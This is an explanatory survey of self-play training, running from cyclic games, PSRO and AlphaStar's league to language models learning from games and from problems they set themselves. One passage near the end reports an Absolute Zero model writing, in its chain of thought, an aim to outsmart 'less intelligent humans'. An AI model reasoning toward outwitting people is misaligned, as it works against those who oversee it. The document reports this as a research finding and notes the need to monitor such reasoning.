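Suppose program A beats B in 80% of games, B beats C in 80%, and A and C are even. If each program's rating is its average $\phi$ (win probability minus 0.5) against all three programs, itself included, A gets 0.1, B gets 0 and C gets −0.1. Based on these ratings alone, A would beat B 60% of the time, B would beat C 60%, and A would beat C 70%. The cycle adds another 20 percentage points to A's chances against B, B's against C and C's against A. A developer who saw only the two 80% results might expect A to beat C easily, although the two are evenly matched.

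Self-play works well where strategies can be ranked from weakest to strongest, because beating the latest version then means beating all the weaker ones. Where strategies beat each other in a cycle, as in rock-paper-scissors, a gain against one opponent comes with a loss against another. Developers therefore need to know how much of a game is cyclic at the learner's current level.

*Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues, 2020) proposes an answer for the games that people enjoy playing. It pictures the strategies in a game as a spinning top, where height is skill and width is the number of strategies at that level that beat one another in cycles. The upper end is narrow because very strong players differ less in style, and the lower end is narrow because few strategies lose to everything. In between, many styles of similar overall strength counter each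 other, so a learner can keep changing style without becoming more skilled.

"Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops" proves that there can be enormous cycles among strategies of middling skill, in which each strategy beats the next and the last beats the first. In the proof, two Go programs begin by placing stones on separate halves of the board to spell out their identification numbers. Each then looks up in a table which of them is supposed to win, and the designated loser plays to lose. The table can contain any pattern of wins, including a giant cycle. Since half a Go board can encode about 1,000 bits, there is a cycle of at least $2^{1000}$ strategies. Nobody would design a serious player this way, so the proof shows that long cycles exist but doesn't show that training would run into them.

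In one set of experiments, researchers collected roughly 1,000 programs of varying strength for each of several games, then simulated learning with a population of fixed size. At each step, the weakest available program that could beat the population on average replaced the oldest member. Small populations cycled among programs without reaching the strongest one. Populations above a critical size reached it in almost every game of the kind people play.

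If a population contains rock, paper and scissors, any new strategy that beats all three must come from a higher level of skill, because no strategy at their level can. A population of one is enough to drive improvement in a game where all strategies can be ranked from weakest to strongest, but no population is large enough in a purely cyclic game, because there is no higher level to reach.

In Colonel Blotto, two players secretly divide a budget among several battlefields. The range of strategies doesn't narrow as players improve, and better players have to mix more and more of them to avoid being predictable. Czarnecki and colleagues chose their games partly because people find them rewarding to play, which may favour games with clear levels of skill. Their results are therefore weaker evidence of similar narrowing in contests that nobody designed for enjoyment.

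The picture may also explain why AlphaGo Zero needed only a single best opponent to train against. Czarnecki and colleagues suggest that search, a suitable network design or imitating people early on can start a program at a higher skill level, where fewer styles compete. However, Leibo and colleagues cite research that found cycles in Go between versions of AlphaGo and Zen, an earlier Go program.

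### Keeping more than one opponent

The easiest remedy is to save old versions and keep playing against them. Bansal and colleagues trained AI wrestlers against four different selections of past opponents, then had the four types compete with each other. The table shows each type's average win rate against the other three. The two columns are separate tournaments, and draws count as neither wins nor losses.

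| Training opponents | Humanoid win rate | Ant win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Newest version only | 25% | 34% |
| Most recent fifth | 40% | 36% |
| Most recent half | 63% | 36% |
| Entire history | 35% | 50% |

Training only against the newest version of the opponent worked worst for both the ant and the humanoid, but the best choice of opponents differed between them. Bansal and colleagues suggest that even an untrained ant is a useful opponent in a small ring, while an untrained humanoid falls over within a few steps, so the learner gains nothing from facing it. Old opponents prevent a learner from forgetting skills only if they are good enough to test those skills.

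Old versions of one network also share a history, so they may all miss the same weakness. The researchers therefore trained three wrestlers together and picked opponents from the current and past versions of all three. The best humanoid from this group clearly beat the best of three trained separately. For ants, the extra variety made little difference, perhaps because separate training runs produced similar ants anyway.

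*A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) introduces policy-space response oracles (PSRO), a general method for choosing the opponents a policy trains against. PSRO begins with one policy that acts at random. In each round, the existing policies play each other, and PSRO uses a table of the results to calculate how much weight each policy should have as an opponent. Reinforcement learning then trains a new policy against that weighted mixture, and the new policy joins the population for the next round.

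The weights determine the kind of learning. With all the weight on the newest policy, each version learns only to beat the last, as in the first rock-paper-scissors example. Equal weights give fictitious play. A third option is to take the weights from the Nash equilibrium of the current table, which gives no weight to opponents that add nothing to the best mixture. Part of the computation goes into filling in the table, because a two-player game with 100 policies has 4,950 different pairings, and each needs enough games for a reliable estimate.

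Balduzzi and colleagues added a variant in which each policy in the equilibrium trains only against those it already beats or draws with. This keeps the population varied, although a learner would normally work on its weaknesses. If rock trains against paper, it becomes more like scissors, and if all three train against whatever beats them, they grow alike.

The researchers compared the methods on Colonel Blotto with 10 coins and three battlefields, and on a related game with continuous choices. For the same number of training steps, the new variant produced the strongest populations. Ordinary self-play did worst when judged by its final policy alone. When the researchers kept every policy it had produced, it slightly beat the two older PSRO methods in Blotto, so part of its disadvantage came from discarding its old versions. If every policy has some peculiar flaw, the new variant can fill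 the population with specialists that each exploit one flaw and do little else.

### AlphaStar's league

DeepMind used a population on a much larger scale for AlphaStar, a program that plays the video game StarCraft II (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, 2019, *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*). Players gather resources, build armies and fight in real time, and they can't see everything their opponent does. An army that beats one kind of opponent may be helpless against another, so the game has many cycles.

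KDnuggets' *The Reinforcement-Learning Methods that Allow AlphaStar to Outcompete Almost All Human Players* (2019) describes three types of agent in AlphaStar's league. Main agents trained against themselves and against frozen copies of every player in the league. Main exploiters trained against the main agents to find their weaknesses. League exploiters trained against all the frozen copies to find weaknesses the whole league shared. All three types regularly added frozen copies of themselves to the league.

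An exploiter doesn't need to be a good all-round player. If a main agent is vulnerable to one early attack, an exploiter can specialise in that attack, and a frozen copy of it then stays in the league to keep testing the main agents. After adding a copy, an exploiter could return to its starting network, which had learned from human games, and look for another weakness without keeping the tactics it had last specialised in.

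For many of the main agents' games, the league chose opponents from past players, favouring those that were harder to beat. If a main agent beats a past player in a share $x$ of their games, that player gets a weight of $(1-x)^2$. Its chance of selection is its weight divided by the sum of all the weights. An alternative weight, $x(1-x)$, favours even matches.

| Main agent's win rate, $x$ | Weight, $(1-x)^2$ | Chance of selection | Chance under $x(1-x)$ |
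|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.01 | 1% | 18% |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 28% | 50% |
| 0.2 | 0.64 | 71% | 32% |

The rule also helps correct forgetting. If the main agent's win rate against an old player drops from 0.9 to 0.5, that player's weight rises 25-fold, so the agent practices against it more. The rule's drawback is that an opponent the agent can't beat at all gets the greatest weight, although such one-sided games provide little information. The alternative avoids this but spends much less time on the hardest opponents.

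DeepMind (2019) reports that AlphaStar reached Grandmaster level, StarCraft's top league, with all three of the game's playable races. On the official server it ranked above 99.8% of active players, under the same conditions as people, though some people may still have been better. AlphaStar didn't learn only from other AI systems, because every player in its training league started from a network trained on human games. League training made those human skills stronger and harder to exploit, but the result doesn't show what the league would have achieved starting from random play.

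A league can train its main agents only against the attacks that its other members discover, and AlphaStar's exploiters did not find every weakness. *A Robust and Opponent-Aware League Training Method for StarCraft II*, a later attempt to improve the league, gives each exploiter a specific goal and reports that this makes it much better at finding weaknesses than AlphaStar's exploiters.

### Winning more without getting better

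If a learner's win rate against its training partner rises from 50% to 70%, the learner may have improved, the partner may have become worse, for example by forgetting a defence, or the learner may have found a trick that works only against this partner. The win rate alone doesn't show which of these happened. It can also fall while a player is learning, as happened to the hiders. Small teams often ran out of time to lock every box, so their reward kept dropping even after they had found the right defence.

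Testing the learner against saved opponents can separate some of these explanations. If the learner also does better against a version of its partner saved before the rise, the partner's decline can't be the whole cause. If it also beats opponents from a separate training run, it is less likely to be relying on a trick that works only on its partner. Bansal and colleagues discovered the wrestlers' overfitting by testing them against such outside opponents.

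Elo ratings are less useful when there are cycles, because they give each player only one number. Rock, paper and scissors have equal average results, so they get equal ratings, though each loses every game against one of the others. A full table of results between saved versions shows the cycle. Baker and colleagues add that even a reliable rise in Elo doesn't show whether a player has learned a new skill or improved an old one.

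Balduzzi and colleagues propose comparing whole populations. Each side chooses the mixture of its policies that does best against the other side, and the expected result is

$$v(P,Q) = \mathbf{p}^{\top} A\, \mathbf{q}$$

where $A$ is the table of results between the two populations, and $\mathbf{p}$ and $\mathbf{q}$ are the mixtures. A population with only rock loses to one that has all three moves, because the larger one can play paper every time. The measure never falls when a population gains a member, so running in circles can't look like repeated progress. It has a blind spot, though. Two populations that can both play the equilibrium come out equal even if one is much better at punishing a weak opponent.

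A harder test is to freeze a policy and train a new opponent only to beat it. AlphaStar's main exploiters served a similar purpose during training. If the new opponent wins easily, the policy has a serious weakness, however good its record. If the new opponent loses, the policy may be robust, or the opponent may not have trained long enough or tried the right strategies.

People can play this role too. In 2019, OpenAI Five, a team of five AI players trained by self-play, beat the reigning world champions at the video game Dota 2. Czarnecki and colleagues note that human players still found ways to exploit it. Beating the champions was strong evidence of skill, but a few matches against excellent players cover only a small part of what an opponent might try. Someone looking for a flaw may do things that a champion playing to win would never consider.

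Tests without an opponent come closest to measuring ability itself. The wind test measured how well a wrestler kept its balance, and a drone's lap time on an empty course doesn't depend on a rival's mistakes. But these tests cover only the skills someone thought to measure, and they can miss ones that matter in a contest. For example, a drone that sets the fastest lap alone may still crash when another drone cuts in front of it.

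## Do language models get better at other tasks by playing against each other?

A Go program that trains by self-play gets better at Go, which is all its developers expect. Researchers who make language models play games usually want the models to practise habits such as working through cases or weighing probabilities, and then to use them on mathematics and science questions that never came up in the games. If this works, a computer could generate unlimited practice in reasoning, using the rules of the game to check the results.

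### How SPIRAL trains a model

In *SPIRAL*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) had a language model play three text games against itself. The first is tic-tac-toe. The second is Kuhn Poker, which reduces poker to betting and bluffing with three cards, one for each player and one left over. The third is Simple Negotiation, in which the players trade resources that each values differently.

The same network plays both sides, and a prompt tells it which player it is. On each turn it reads the state of the game as text, writes its reasoning and then gives a move. It receives no reward until the game ends, when the winner gets +1 and the loser −1, or both get 0 for a draw. Training then makes everything the winner wrote in that game, including its reasoning, more likely, and everything the loser wrote less likely.

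The two seats are not equally good, though, so a win from the better seat says less about how well the model played. SPIRAL therefore keeps a separate running average, or baseline, for each game $G$ and seat $p$. After a game with result $R_p$, it updates the baseline and trains on the difference:

$$b_{G,p} \leftarrow 0.95\,b_{G,p} + 0.05\,R_p, \qquad A_{G,p} = R_p - b_{G,p}$$

By the end of training, the player who moved first was winning about 62% of self-play games. In a single game with that win rate and no draws, the baselines would settle near +0.25 for the first player and −0.25 for the second. A win would then count as 0.75 for the first player and 1.25 for the second.

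The main test used Qwen3-4B-Base, a four-billion-parameter model from the Chinese company Alibaba. It is a base model, trained to predict text but not to follow instructions. Its average score on eight benchmarks, six on mathematics and two on science and general knowledge, rose from 34.0 before the games to 44.5 after them.

Liu and colleagues also trained the same base model to imitate 25,000 winning games that a larger model, Qwen3-32B, had played against itself. That raised the average to only 39.7, and roughly doubling the number of games made no difference. Reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, the subject that most of the benchmarks test, raised the average to 46.0, and training on three simple games came within 1.5 points of that.

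Liu and colleagues used another language model, GPT-4.1, to look for patterns in the written reasoning and find out what had carried over. Late in training, case-by-case analysis appeared in 72% of the poker games and 71% of the maths solutions, while expected-value calculations appeared in 78% of the games but only 28% of the solutions. These results fit the idea that the model learned general habits from the games, but they are weak evidence, because a habit can appear in both games and maths without having spread from one to the other.

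### Training against a rival that stays the same

SPIRAL also includes a rare test of learning from another company's model. Liu and colleagues trained the Qwen model at Kuhn Poker against Google's Gemini-2.0-Flash-Lite, which did not change during the run. They compared Qwen's win rates with those in self-play, where the opponent was a copy of Qwen from 16 steps earlier.

| Training step | Win rate against the fixed Gemini model | Win rate in self-play |
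|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0% | 52.3% |
| 128 | 37.5% | 51.7% |
| 384 | 62.5% | 50.9% |

The model learned to beat Gemini, but this barely improved its other abilities. Liu and colleagues report some early improvement, then a plateau, and a final benchmark average of 33.4, slightly below the starting average. Training by self-play on the same poker game raised the average to 43.4. Training against a fixed model from the French company Mistral worked even worse than training against Gemini, with a final average of 29.6.

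The model's win rate against Gemini was 62.5%, which gives a reward variance of 0.94, close to the maximum of 1. The later games were therefore still informative about how to beat Gemini, so one-sided results can't explain why the run stopped helping. Liu and colleagues think the model learned to exploit Gemini's habits and could win without developing its reasoning further. The individual scores are more mixed than the average. The model gained 8 points on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge across many subjects, but lost nearly 13 on AMC-23, a set of competition maths problems.

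This is evidence against using a fixed rival as a long-term teacher, but it comes from one very small game. The win rates against Gemini are all multiples of one eighth, which suggests they may be based on few games. The experiment also can't show what would happen if the rival kept learning too. No experiment in this section has two separately built models that both learn from their games.

The self-play model's win rate against itself stayed near 50%, so measuring its progress required an outside opponent. Against Gemini-2.0-Flash, a related Google model, its win rate rose from 12.5% to 67.4%. On a wider set of six games, three of which it had never played, it won 59.5%, compared with 18.7% for the base model. However, the ordinary instruction-trained version of the same model won 57.6% without any of this game training. Much of the improvement may therefore be in skills that any instruction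 training provides, such as following the rules and answering in the required format.

### How the written reasoning disappeared

When Liu and colleagues removed the separate baselines, the model gradually stopped writing out its reasoning before each move. The reasoning shrank from about 2,000 characters to almost none, until the model answered with only a move, such as "bet". Its maths score fell from 35% to 12%. The paper gives different starting points for this collapse, between steps 100 and 200. With the baselines, the reasoning stayed at around 1,300 to 1,500 characters and the scores kept rising.

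Liu and colleagues blame noisy updates. Without the baselines, the model gets the same credit for winning from a good seat as from a bad one, so each update partly reflects where it sat. The reward also depends only on who won. If a bare "bet" wins as often as one preceded by a page of analysis, both earn the same reward. The model can therefore lose the habit of analysis, which it needs for mathematics, and still play adequately.

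### Imitating a stronger player first

SPIRAL's three games are a small curriculum, and writing more by hand is slow. In *GAMESMITH*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had language models write new games. One model designs a game, and another writes the code for its rules inside a template that neither can change. The template assigns the rewards and controls which information each player can see. A model from a different family then programs the same game from its description, without seeing the first program. If the two programs ever give different winners, the researchers discard the game. This procedure added 26 games to SPIRAL's three, for a total of 29 families with 336 variants.

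In the first stage of training, Qwen3-32B plays the games against itself, and the smaller model learns to reproduce its reasoning and moves. In the second stage, the smaller model plays against itself, as in SPIRAL. The table gives Qwen3-4B-Base's average score on 13 benchmarks after different kinds of training.

| Training | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 45.5 |
| Imitating the larger model's moves without its reasoning | 28.8 |
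| Imitating it on SPIRAL's three games | 60.6 |
| Imitating it on reasoning problems that are not games | 60.8 |
| Imitating it on the GameSmith games | 62.5 |
| The same, followed by self-play | 64.9 |

Imitation accounted for 17.0 of the 19.4 points gained, or about 88%. Reasoning examples from ordinary problems worked almost as well as those from games. The reasoning itself was essential, because when the model learned to copy only the moves, its score fell far below its starting point, much as SPIRAL's maths score did when the written reasoning disappeared.

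With so many variants, the self-play stage also needed a different baseline. SPIRAL's running average works when the model plays each game constantly, but here it might meet a variant only a few times. Li and colleagues combine the average result $\bar{y}$ of the other recent games of the same kind with a prediction $m$ based on the game's rules, its size and the player's seat:

$$b = \frac{K\bar{y} + \kappa m}{K + \kappa}$$

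Here $K$ is the number of those other games, and $\kappa$ is a constant, set to 4, that sets the prediction's weight. If four other games averaged +0.5 and the prediction was +0.1, the baseline would be +0.3. The researchers also adjust for how good the player's position is at each move. With SPIRAL's original baselines, self-play on the same games reached only 62.7, a gain of 0.2 points. The gain from self-play can therefore depend heavily on a detail of the training method.

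### Why the two experiments seem to disagree

In SPIRAL, self-play beat imitation by almost 5 points, whereas in GameSmith, imitation produced most of the gain. Much of this difference comes from the benchmarks. Six of GameSmith's 13 benchmarks test logical deduction or keeping track of a changing situation, which SPIRAL's eight do not test separately. Those six accounted for nearly two thirds of the gain from imitation. On GameSmith's other seven benchmarks, which cover mathematics and knowledge, imitating play in SPIRAL's three games raised scores by about 6.6 points, close to the 5.7 points that SPIRAL reported.

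Where a model started explains most of the remaining differences in how much it gained. The next table shows how much self-play improved various models' scores. The scores in the last two rows come from GameSmith's benchmarks, so only the gains are roughly comparable with the other rows.

| Starting model | Before self-play | After | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 34.0 | 44.5 | 10.5 |
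| Qwen3-8B-Base | 39.5 | 49.6 | 10.1 |
| Octothinker-8B-Base | 25.8 | 33.8 | 8.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.9 | 25.9 | 2.0 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base after maths training | 46.0 | 47.9 | 1.9 |
| DeepSeek-Distill-Qwen-7B | 60.4 | 61.8 | 1.4 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base after imitating SPIRAL's three games | 60.6 | 62.5 | 1.9 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base after imitating GameSmith's games | 62.5 | 64.9 | 2.4 |

Self-play added 8 to 10 points to models with only base training, and about 2 points to models that had already learned to follow instructions or solve reasoning problems. Imitation and self-play probably teach some of the same basic skills, so whichever comes first produces most of the improvement. GameSmith's main comparison doesn't include self-play applied directly to the base model, so the 88% applies to training with imitation first and is weak evidence of how much self-play could achieve by itself.

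Li and colleagues found that the benefit of training on more games levelled off after about 1,000, far fewer than the 25,000 used in SPIRAL's imitation run or the 8,208 in GameSmith's. But increasing the variety from 4 families of games to 23, with the number of games held constant, raised the average from 59.1 to 63.5.

*Self-playing Adversarial Language Game Enhances LLM Reasoning* (2024) describes an earlier system, SPAG, in which Meta's LLaMA-2-7B learned a word game called Adversarial Taboo. The attacker tries to get the defender to say a secret word without realising it, while the defender tries to guess the word. This model also started with imitation, copying games played by GPT-4 before playing against itself. Its developers mixed general questions and answers into the training to keep it from fitting too closely to the game, which makes it harder to credit the game alone for improvements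 on other tasks.

Imitation is the better choice for a developer with access to a stronger model, though taking the examples from a competitor's model raises problems of its own. A laboratory whose model is already the strongest has no better model to imitate, so it would have to rely on self-play or some other source of new problems. These results suggest that self-play on simple games would add only a little to a well-trained model, but the experiments in the table cover only small models, so this is a guess about the largest ones.

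### Did the games teach reasoning?

A model can score higher after playing games without having learned any reasoning from them. One warning sign is how much the gains vary between models. In SPIRAL, Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gained only 2.0 points, while Octothinker, a base model derived from Llama, gained 8.0. The small gain may have more to do with earlier training than with model family, because Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had already received instruction training, and an instruction-trained Qwen model gained only one to two points in the same study.

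The GameSmith results for Mistral-Nemo-Instruct-2407 are harder to explain this way, because the model also gained little from imitation. Imitating the larger model on SPIRAL's games lowered its average from 43.1 to 42.7. The GameSmith games raised it to 47.9, but ordinary reasoning problems raised it to 53.7. GLM-4-9B-0414, an instruction-trained model from another Chinese developer, gained 10.8 points from imitating the GameSmith games, so prior instruction training can't fully explain why Mistral gained so little.

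A more serious objection is that some Qwen models improve even with meaningless rewards, as Rulin Shao and colleagues reported in 2025. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on unreliable rewards, training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards raised its score on MATH-500, a set of 500 maths problems, by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Llama and OLMo2, an open model, improved little or got worse with random rewards. Even for Qwen, most of the gain disappeared on problems from the 2025 AIME, an American mathematics competition.

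Random rewards should roughly cancel out over many updates, but they can still help, and researchers disagree about why. One explanation is clipping, a common limit on how far an update can change the probability of an answer. It may push the model towards habits it already has, such as solving maths problems in the style of computer code. Critics reply that this effect is too small, and that some models outside the Qwen family also improve.

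Another explanation is that the model had memorized test problems. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reconstructed the remaining text for 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B, which suggests that Qwen had seen many of the problems before. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) argues that meaningless rewards lead the model to recall memorized answers instead of reasoning.

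The wording and format of the prompt can also affect results. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) warns that Qwen's maths models are very sensitive to prompt format. If a model scores badly at first only because it doesn't put its answer in the expected place, learning to do so can look like better reasoning. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) found that the prompt also changes the effect of training with random rewards. When OLMo-2 was trained this way on meaningless strings of text, adding an instruction to solve a maths problem sharply changed the outcome.

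Liu and colleagues answer this objection with a run in which the opponent moved at random. The model collapsed instead of improving, and they conclude that rewards of this kind are not enough. But playing a random opponent doesn't make the rewards random. A model that plays sensibly will usually beat such an opponent, so its rewards still reflect the quality of its moves, though they may become too uniform for the model to learn much from them. The collapse shows that Qwen doesn't improve by playing against just any opponent. A more direct test would keep the self-play but decide the winner by coin toss.

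The run against Gemini is better evidence against this objection. If almost any reinforcement learning improved this Qwen model, that run should have improved it too, since it used the same poker game and rewards based on real results. But the benchmark average did not rise. The self-play model also did better on larger versions of its games, where memorised maths answers would not help. On 5×5 tic-tac-toe, it won 27.3% of games, compared with 5.5% for the base model and 17.8% for the model trained by imitation.

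*STRATAGEM* (Feng, Yin and colleagues, 2026) partially replicated SPIRAL's results by running its published code on Qwen3-4B-Base. The average score on the eight benchmarks shared by both papers rose from about 33.1 to 37.5, less than half of the original gain. Minerva Math alone accounted for about half of this smaller increase. The AMC-23 score fell from 50 to 45, a difference of only two questions out of 40. The score on HumanEval, a coding test, rose by almost 10 points, which is some evidence of transfer beyond mathematics.

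The replication is an imperfect test of the original numbers. Feng and colleagues report about 30 GPU-hours for training their own method and say they ran SPIRAL in the same configuration, while the original run took about 200 GPU-hours on newer chips. They also had a reason to want SPIRAL to score lower, because they were promoting a competing method. Their method uses GPT-4 to grade how general the reasoning in each game is, and gives little or no credit for a win by a narrow rule such as "King beats Queen". This raised the average to about 43.3, but it brings back a judge, which the games were meant to avoid.

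### When the players can cooperate

Most uses of language involve some common interest, but a game with one winner and one loser has none. *Efficacy of Language Model Self-Play in Non-Zero-Sum Games* (Liao, Tomlin and Klein, 2024) tested whether this affects how well self-play works. In its game, Deal or No Deal, two players divide a collection of books, hats and balls. Each player knows what the items are worth to itself but not to the other. After exchanging messages, both privately submit the items they want, and if the two lists don't fit together, neither scores anything.

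If a player's items are worth $X$ to it and the other player's are worth $Y$ to their owner, its reward is

$$R = X + \lambda Y$$

With $\lambda = 1$ the players share the total score, so they should cooperate. With $\lambda = 0$ each is scored only on its own items but still needs a deal. With $\lambda = -1$ one side's gain is the other's loss. In each round GPT-3.5 played 500 games against itself, and the researchers then trained it on the conversations that scored above average.

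After up to ten rounds, the average score in self-play had risen from 0.7 to 12.1 in the cooperative version and from 0.4 to 5.8 in the mixed one. The best possible averages were 15 and 7.5. Scores also rose when the models played with people, from 4.6 to 11.6 in the cooperative version and from 0.8 to 4.9 in the mixed one.

These gains came mostly from learning to play by the rules. Two copies of the model reached a valid agreement in 6.8% of games before training and more than 90% afterwards. In mixed games with people that ended in a deal, scores showed almost no upward trend over training, so the model had not become a noticeably better negotiator. When the model had first learned from examples of good games, self-play added little and soon began to make it worse, which fits the pattern in SPIRAL and GameSmith.

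The strictly competitive version failed. Two copies of the model learned to reach agreements with each other, but each submitted the items the other player should receive instead of its own. Their lists were compatible only because both made the same mistake. GPT-4 and human players did not share this convention, and in preliminary tests about 95% of the games with people ended without a deal.

The failure doesn't show that competition is bad for language models in general, because in this version a player who expects to lose can refuse to agree and receive zero, so few games gave the model a useful result to learn from. Tic-tac-toe and Kuhn Poker, two of SPIRAL's three games, avoid this problem because they have no deal to refuse. Liao and colleagues conclude that self-play needs a starting model that already succeeds fairly often, and in the way its developers intend. Otherwise, training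 may reinforce whatever odd behaviour produced the few successes.

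## Can one model set the problems another learns from?

In 1990 the computer scientist W. Daniel Hillis showed that test problems can evolve alongside the programs they test. His programs were sorting networks, fixed sequences of steps that each compare two numbers and swap them if they are in the wrong order. He wanted to sort any 16 numbers with as few comparisons as possible. The best network then known, a human design from 1969, needed 60.

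In *Co-evolving Parasites Improve Simulated Evolution as an Optimization Procedure*, Hillis used simulated evolution, which copies the better networks with random changes and discards the worse ones. By itself, this produced a network with 65 comparisons. Once most networks passed most tests, the tests no longer separated good networks from slightly better ones. He therefore added a second population, of test cases, which survived by exposing failures in the networks. As the networks mastered the easy cases, the tests shifted towards harder ones, and the best network had only 61 comparisons.

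The test cases didn't need to contain any knowledge of sorting, because a computer could check whether a network's output was in order. A language model can write far more varied problems than lists of numbers, but then something has to establish the right answers.

### Puzzles that a computer can check

*Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) solves this by having the model write programs. Its system, the Absolute Zero Reasoner (AZR), uses one language model as both proposer and solver. As proposer, the model writes a short Python program and an input for it. The computer runs the program to get the output, so the answer doesn't depend on the model's judgement.

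Hiding the program, the input or the output gives three kinds of puzzle. Suppose the program adds the two largest numbers in a list, the input is [3, 1, 4] and the output is 7. In deduction, the solver sees the program and the input and predicts the output. In abduction, it sees the program and the output and has to find an input. The computer checks the answer by running the program on it, so any list that produces 7, such as [5, 2], is correct. In induction, the solver sees several inputs with their outputs, plus a short description, and has to write the program. The computer tests that program on examples the solver hasn't seen, so a program that only lists the known answers fails.

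AZR discards a proposed program if it crashes, uses certain risky software packages, or gives different outputs when run twice. It stores the valid puzzles and shows the proposer a few each time, with an instruction to write something different. The only puzzle Zhao and colleagues supplied was a program that returns its input unchanged. "Zero data" is still an exaggeration, since the base model had already trained on a huge amount of human text and code.

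*R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to mathematics problems in ordinary language, which no interpreter can run. It starts with two copies of one base model, a challenger that sets problems and a solver that answers them, and trains them in turn. The solver answers each problem several times, and its most common answer counts as correct. This majority vote makes the method usable on many more kinds of problem, but the most common answer can be wrong.

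### How hard should the problems be?

Both systems reward the proposer according to how often the solver succeeds. If $\hat p$ is the share of the solver's answers that agree with the majority, R-Zero's reward, as Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Updating Stops Being Learning*, set it out, is

$$r = 1 - 2\left|\hat p - \tfrac12\right|$$

At $\hat p = 0.5$ the reward is 1. At 0.1 and 0.9 it is $1 - 2 \times 0.4 = 0.2$. The reward peaks at even odds because the solver's results are most informative there, as in a game between equals. R-Zero also subtracts a penalty for problems that resemble others in the same batch. Without this penalty, the challenger could keep submitting small variations of one good problem.

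AZR's rule is different. A puzzle earns nothing if the solver always fails or always succeeds, and otherwise it earns 1 minus the success rate. This appears to favour puzzles that are almost impossible. But a very hard puzzle often produces no successes at all in a small number of attempts, and then it earns nothing. If the solver makes $n$ independent attempts, each with a chance $p$ of success, the proposer's average reward is

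$$(1-p) - (1-p)^n$$

With eight attempts, this is highest when the solver succeeds about 26% of the time.

| Solver's success rate | R-Zero reward | AZR reward at that measured rate | AZR reward on average, 8 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.47 |
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.50 |
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.10 |

The R-Zero column counts agreement with the majority answer as success, as R-Zero itself does, but agreement and success can differ greatly. An agreement rate of 0.1 over ten attempts means the solver gave ten different answers. An ambiguous problem earns the full reward if the solver's attempts split evenly between two wrong answers.

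### What the solvers gained

Zhao and colleagues tested AZR on coding and mathematics benchmarks and averaged the two subjects.

| Starting model | Before | After | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 16.0 | 19.2 | 3.2 |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Coder | 35.0 | 40.7 | 5.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 39.8 | 46.8 | 7.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Coder | 40.2 | 50.4 | 10.2 |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Coder | 40.1 | 53.3 | 13.2 |

Among the three Coder models, which Alibaba had trained further on code, the larger ones gained more. On tasks like those in training, the 3B model levelled off after about 200 steps while the 7B and 14B models kept improving.

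The paper's main claim is that AZR beats models trained on tens of thousands of human-written problems. The 7B Coder version does, scoring 50.4 against 48.6 for the best earlier model, Open-Reasoner-Zero. But Open-Reasoner-Zero started from the ordinary Qwen2.5-7B and trained on 57,000 human-written problems. AZR reached 46.8 from the same starting point, and Alibaba's own instruction-trained version scored 46.7. On this model, then, self-made puzzles worked about as well as ordinary instruction training and slightly worse than the best set of human problems, which is still impressive for a method that needs no problem writers.

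The transfer from code to mathematics is stronger evidence. AZR's puzzles all involve programs, yet the 7B Coder model trained on them gained 15.2 points in mathematics. Zhao and colleagues compare this with an average gain of 0.65 points for other groups' models trained on human-selected coding problems. Most of these models started from an instruction-trained model that already scored 37.0 in mathematics, so they had less room to improve. The two that started from the same Coder model gained 3.6 and 4.6 points, still far less than 15.2.

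The *R-Zero* project page gives mathematics scores for each round. The "untrained challenger" row shows the solver's score after it practised on problems from a challenger that had not been trained to set them.

| Stage | Qwen3-4B-Base | Qwen3-8B-Base |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 42.6 | 49.2 |
| Untrained challenger | 44.4 | 51.9 |
| Round 1 | 48.1 | 53.4 |
| Round 2 | 48.4 | 53.8 |
| Round 3 | 49.1 | 54.7 |

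The first round accounts for 84% of the smaller model's total gain and 76% of the larger one's. The smaller model's average on three tests of general reasoning and mathematics combined had fallen from 34.9 to 34.6 by the third round.

The Llama-based version of AZR also produced some alarming text. While working on a puzzle, it wrote in its chain of thought that the aim was to "outsmart all these groups of intelligent machines and less intelligent humans". Zhao and colleagues call this the "uh-oh moment" and report several such cases. This is weak evidence that the model had acquired a goal, because the reward depended on the format and final answer, not on the content of the reasoning. But it shows that a model trained without human-written problems can produce reasoning nobody asked for, so someone should monitor that reasoning.

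### Why the gains stop

R-Zero's published results end after three rounds. In *R-Diverse*, Li, He and colleagues (2026) continued to five rounds and saw the smaller model's mathematics score fall from 49.1 to 42.9, almost back to where it started. The larger model's score fell to 53.1, still well above its starting score.

One cause is the majority vote. VentureBeat reports that 79% of R-Zero's majority answers were correct in the first round and 63% in the third, judged against a stronger language model. The challenger is rewarded most when the solver's answers disagree, which is also when a vote is least reliable. Suppose the solver answers a problem correctly 40% of the time and makes the same mistake the other 60%. With nine attempts, the majority is right only about 27% of the time, and training on the majority answer then makes the mistake more likely.

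*Tempo-Zero* (2026), which trains models on questions about video, measured this problem by running programs to find the true answers. The majority answer was wrong for 56.8% of question groups with a 4-billion-parameter model and 48.2% with an 8-billion-parameter one. Keeping only questions with unanimous answers would not have removed the errors, because all eight of the smaller model's answers were the same wrong option in 21.3% of the groups.

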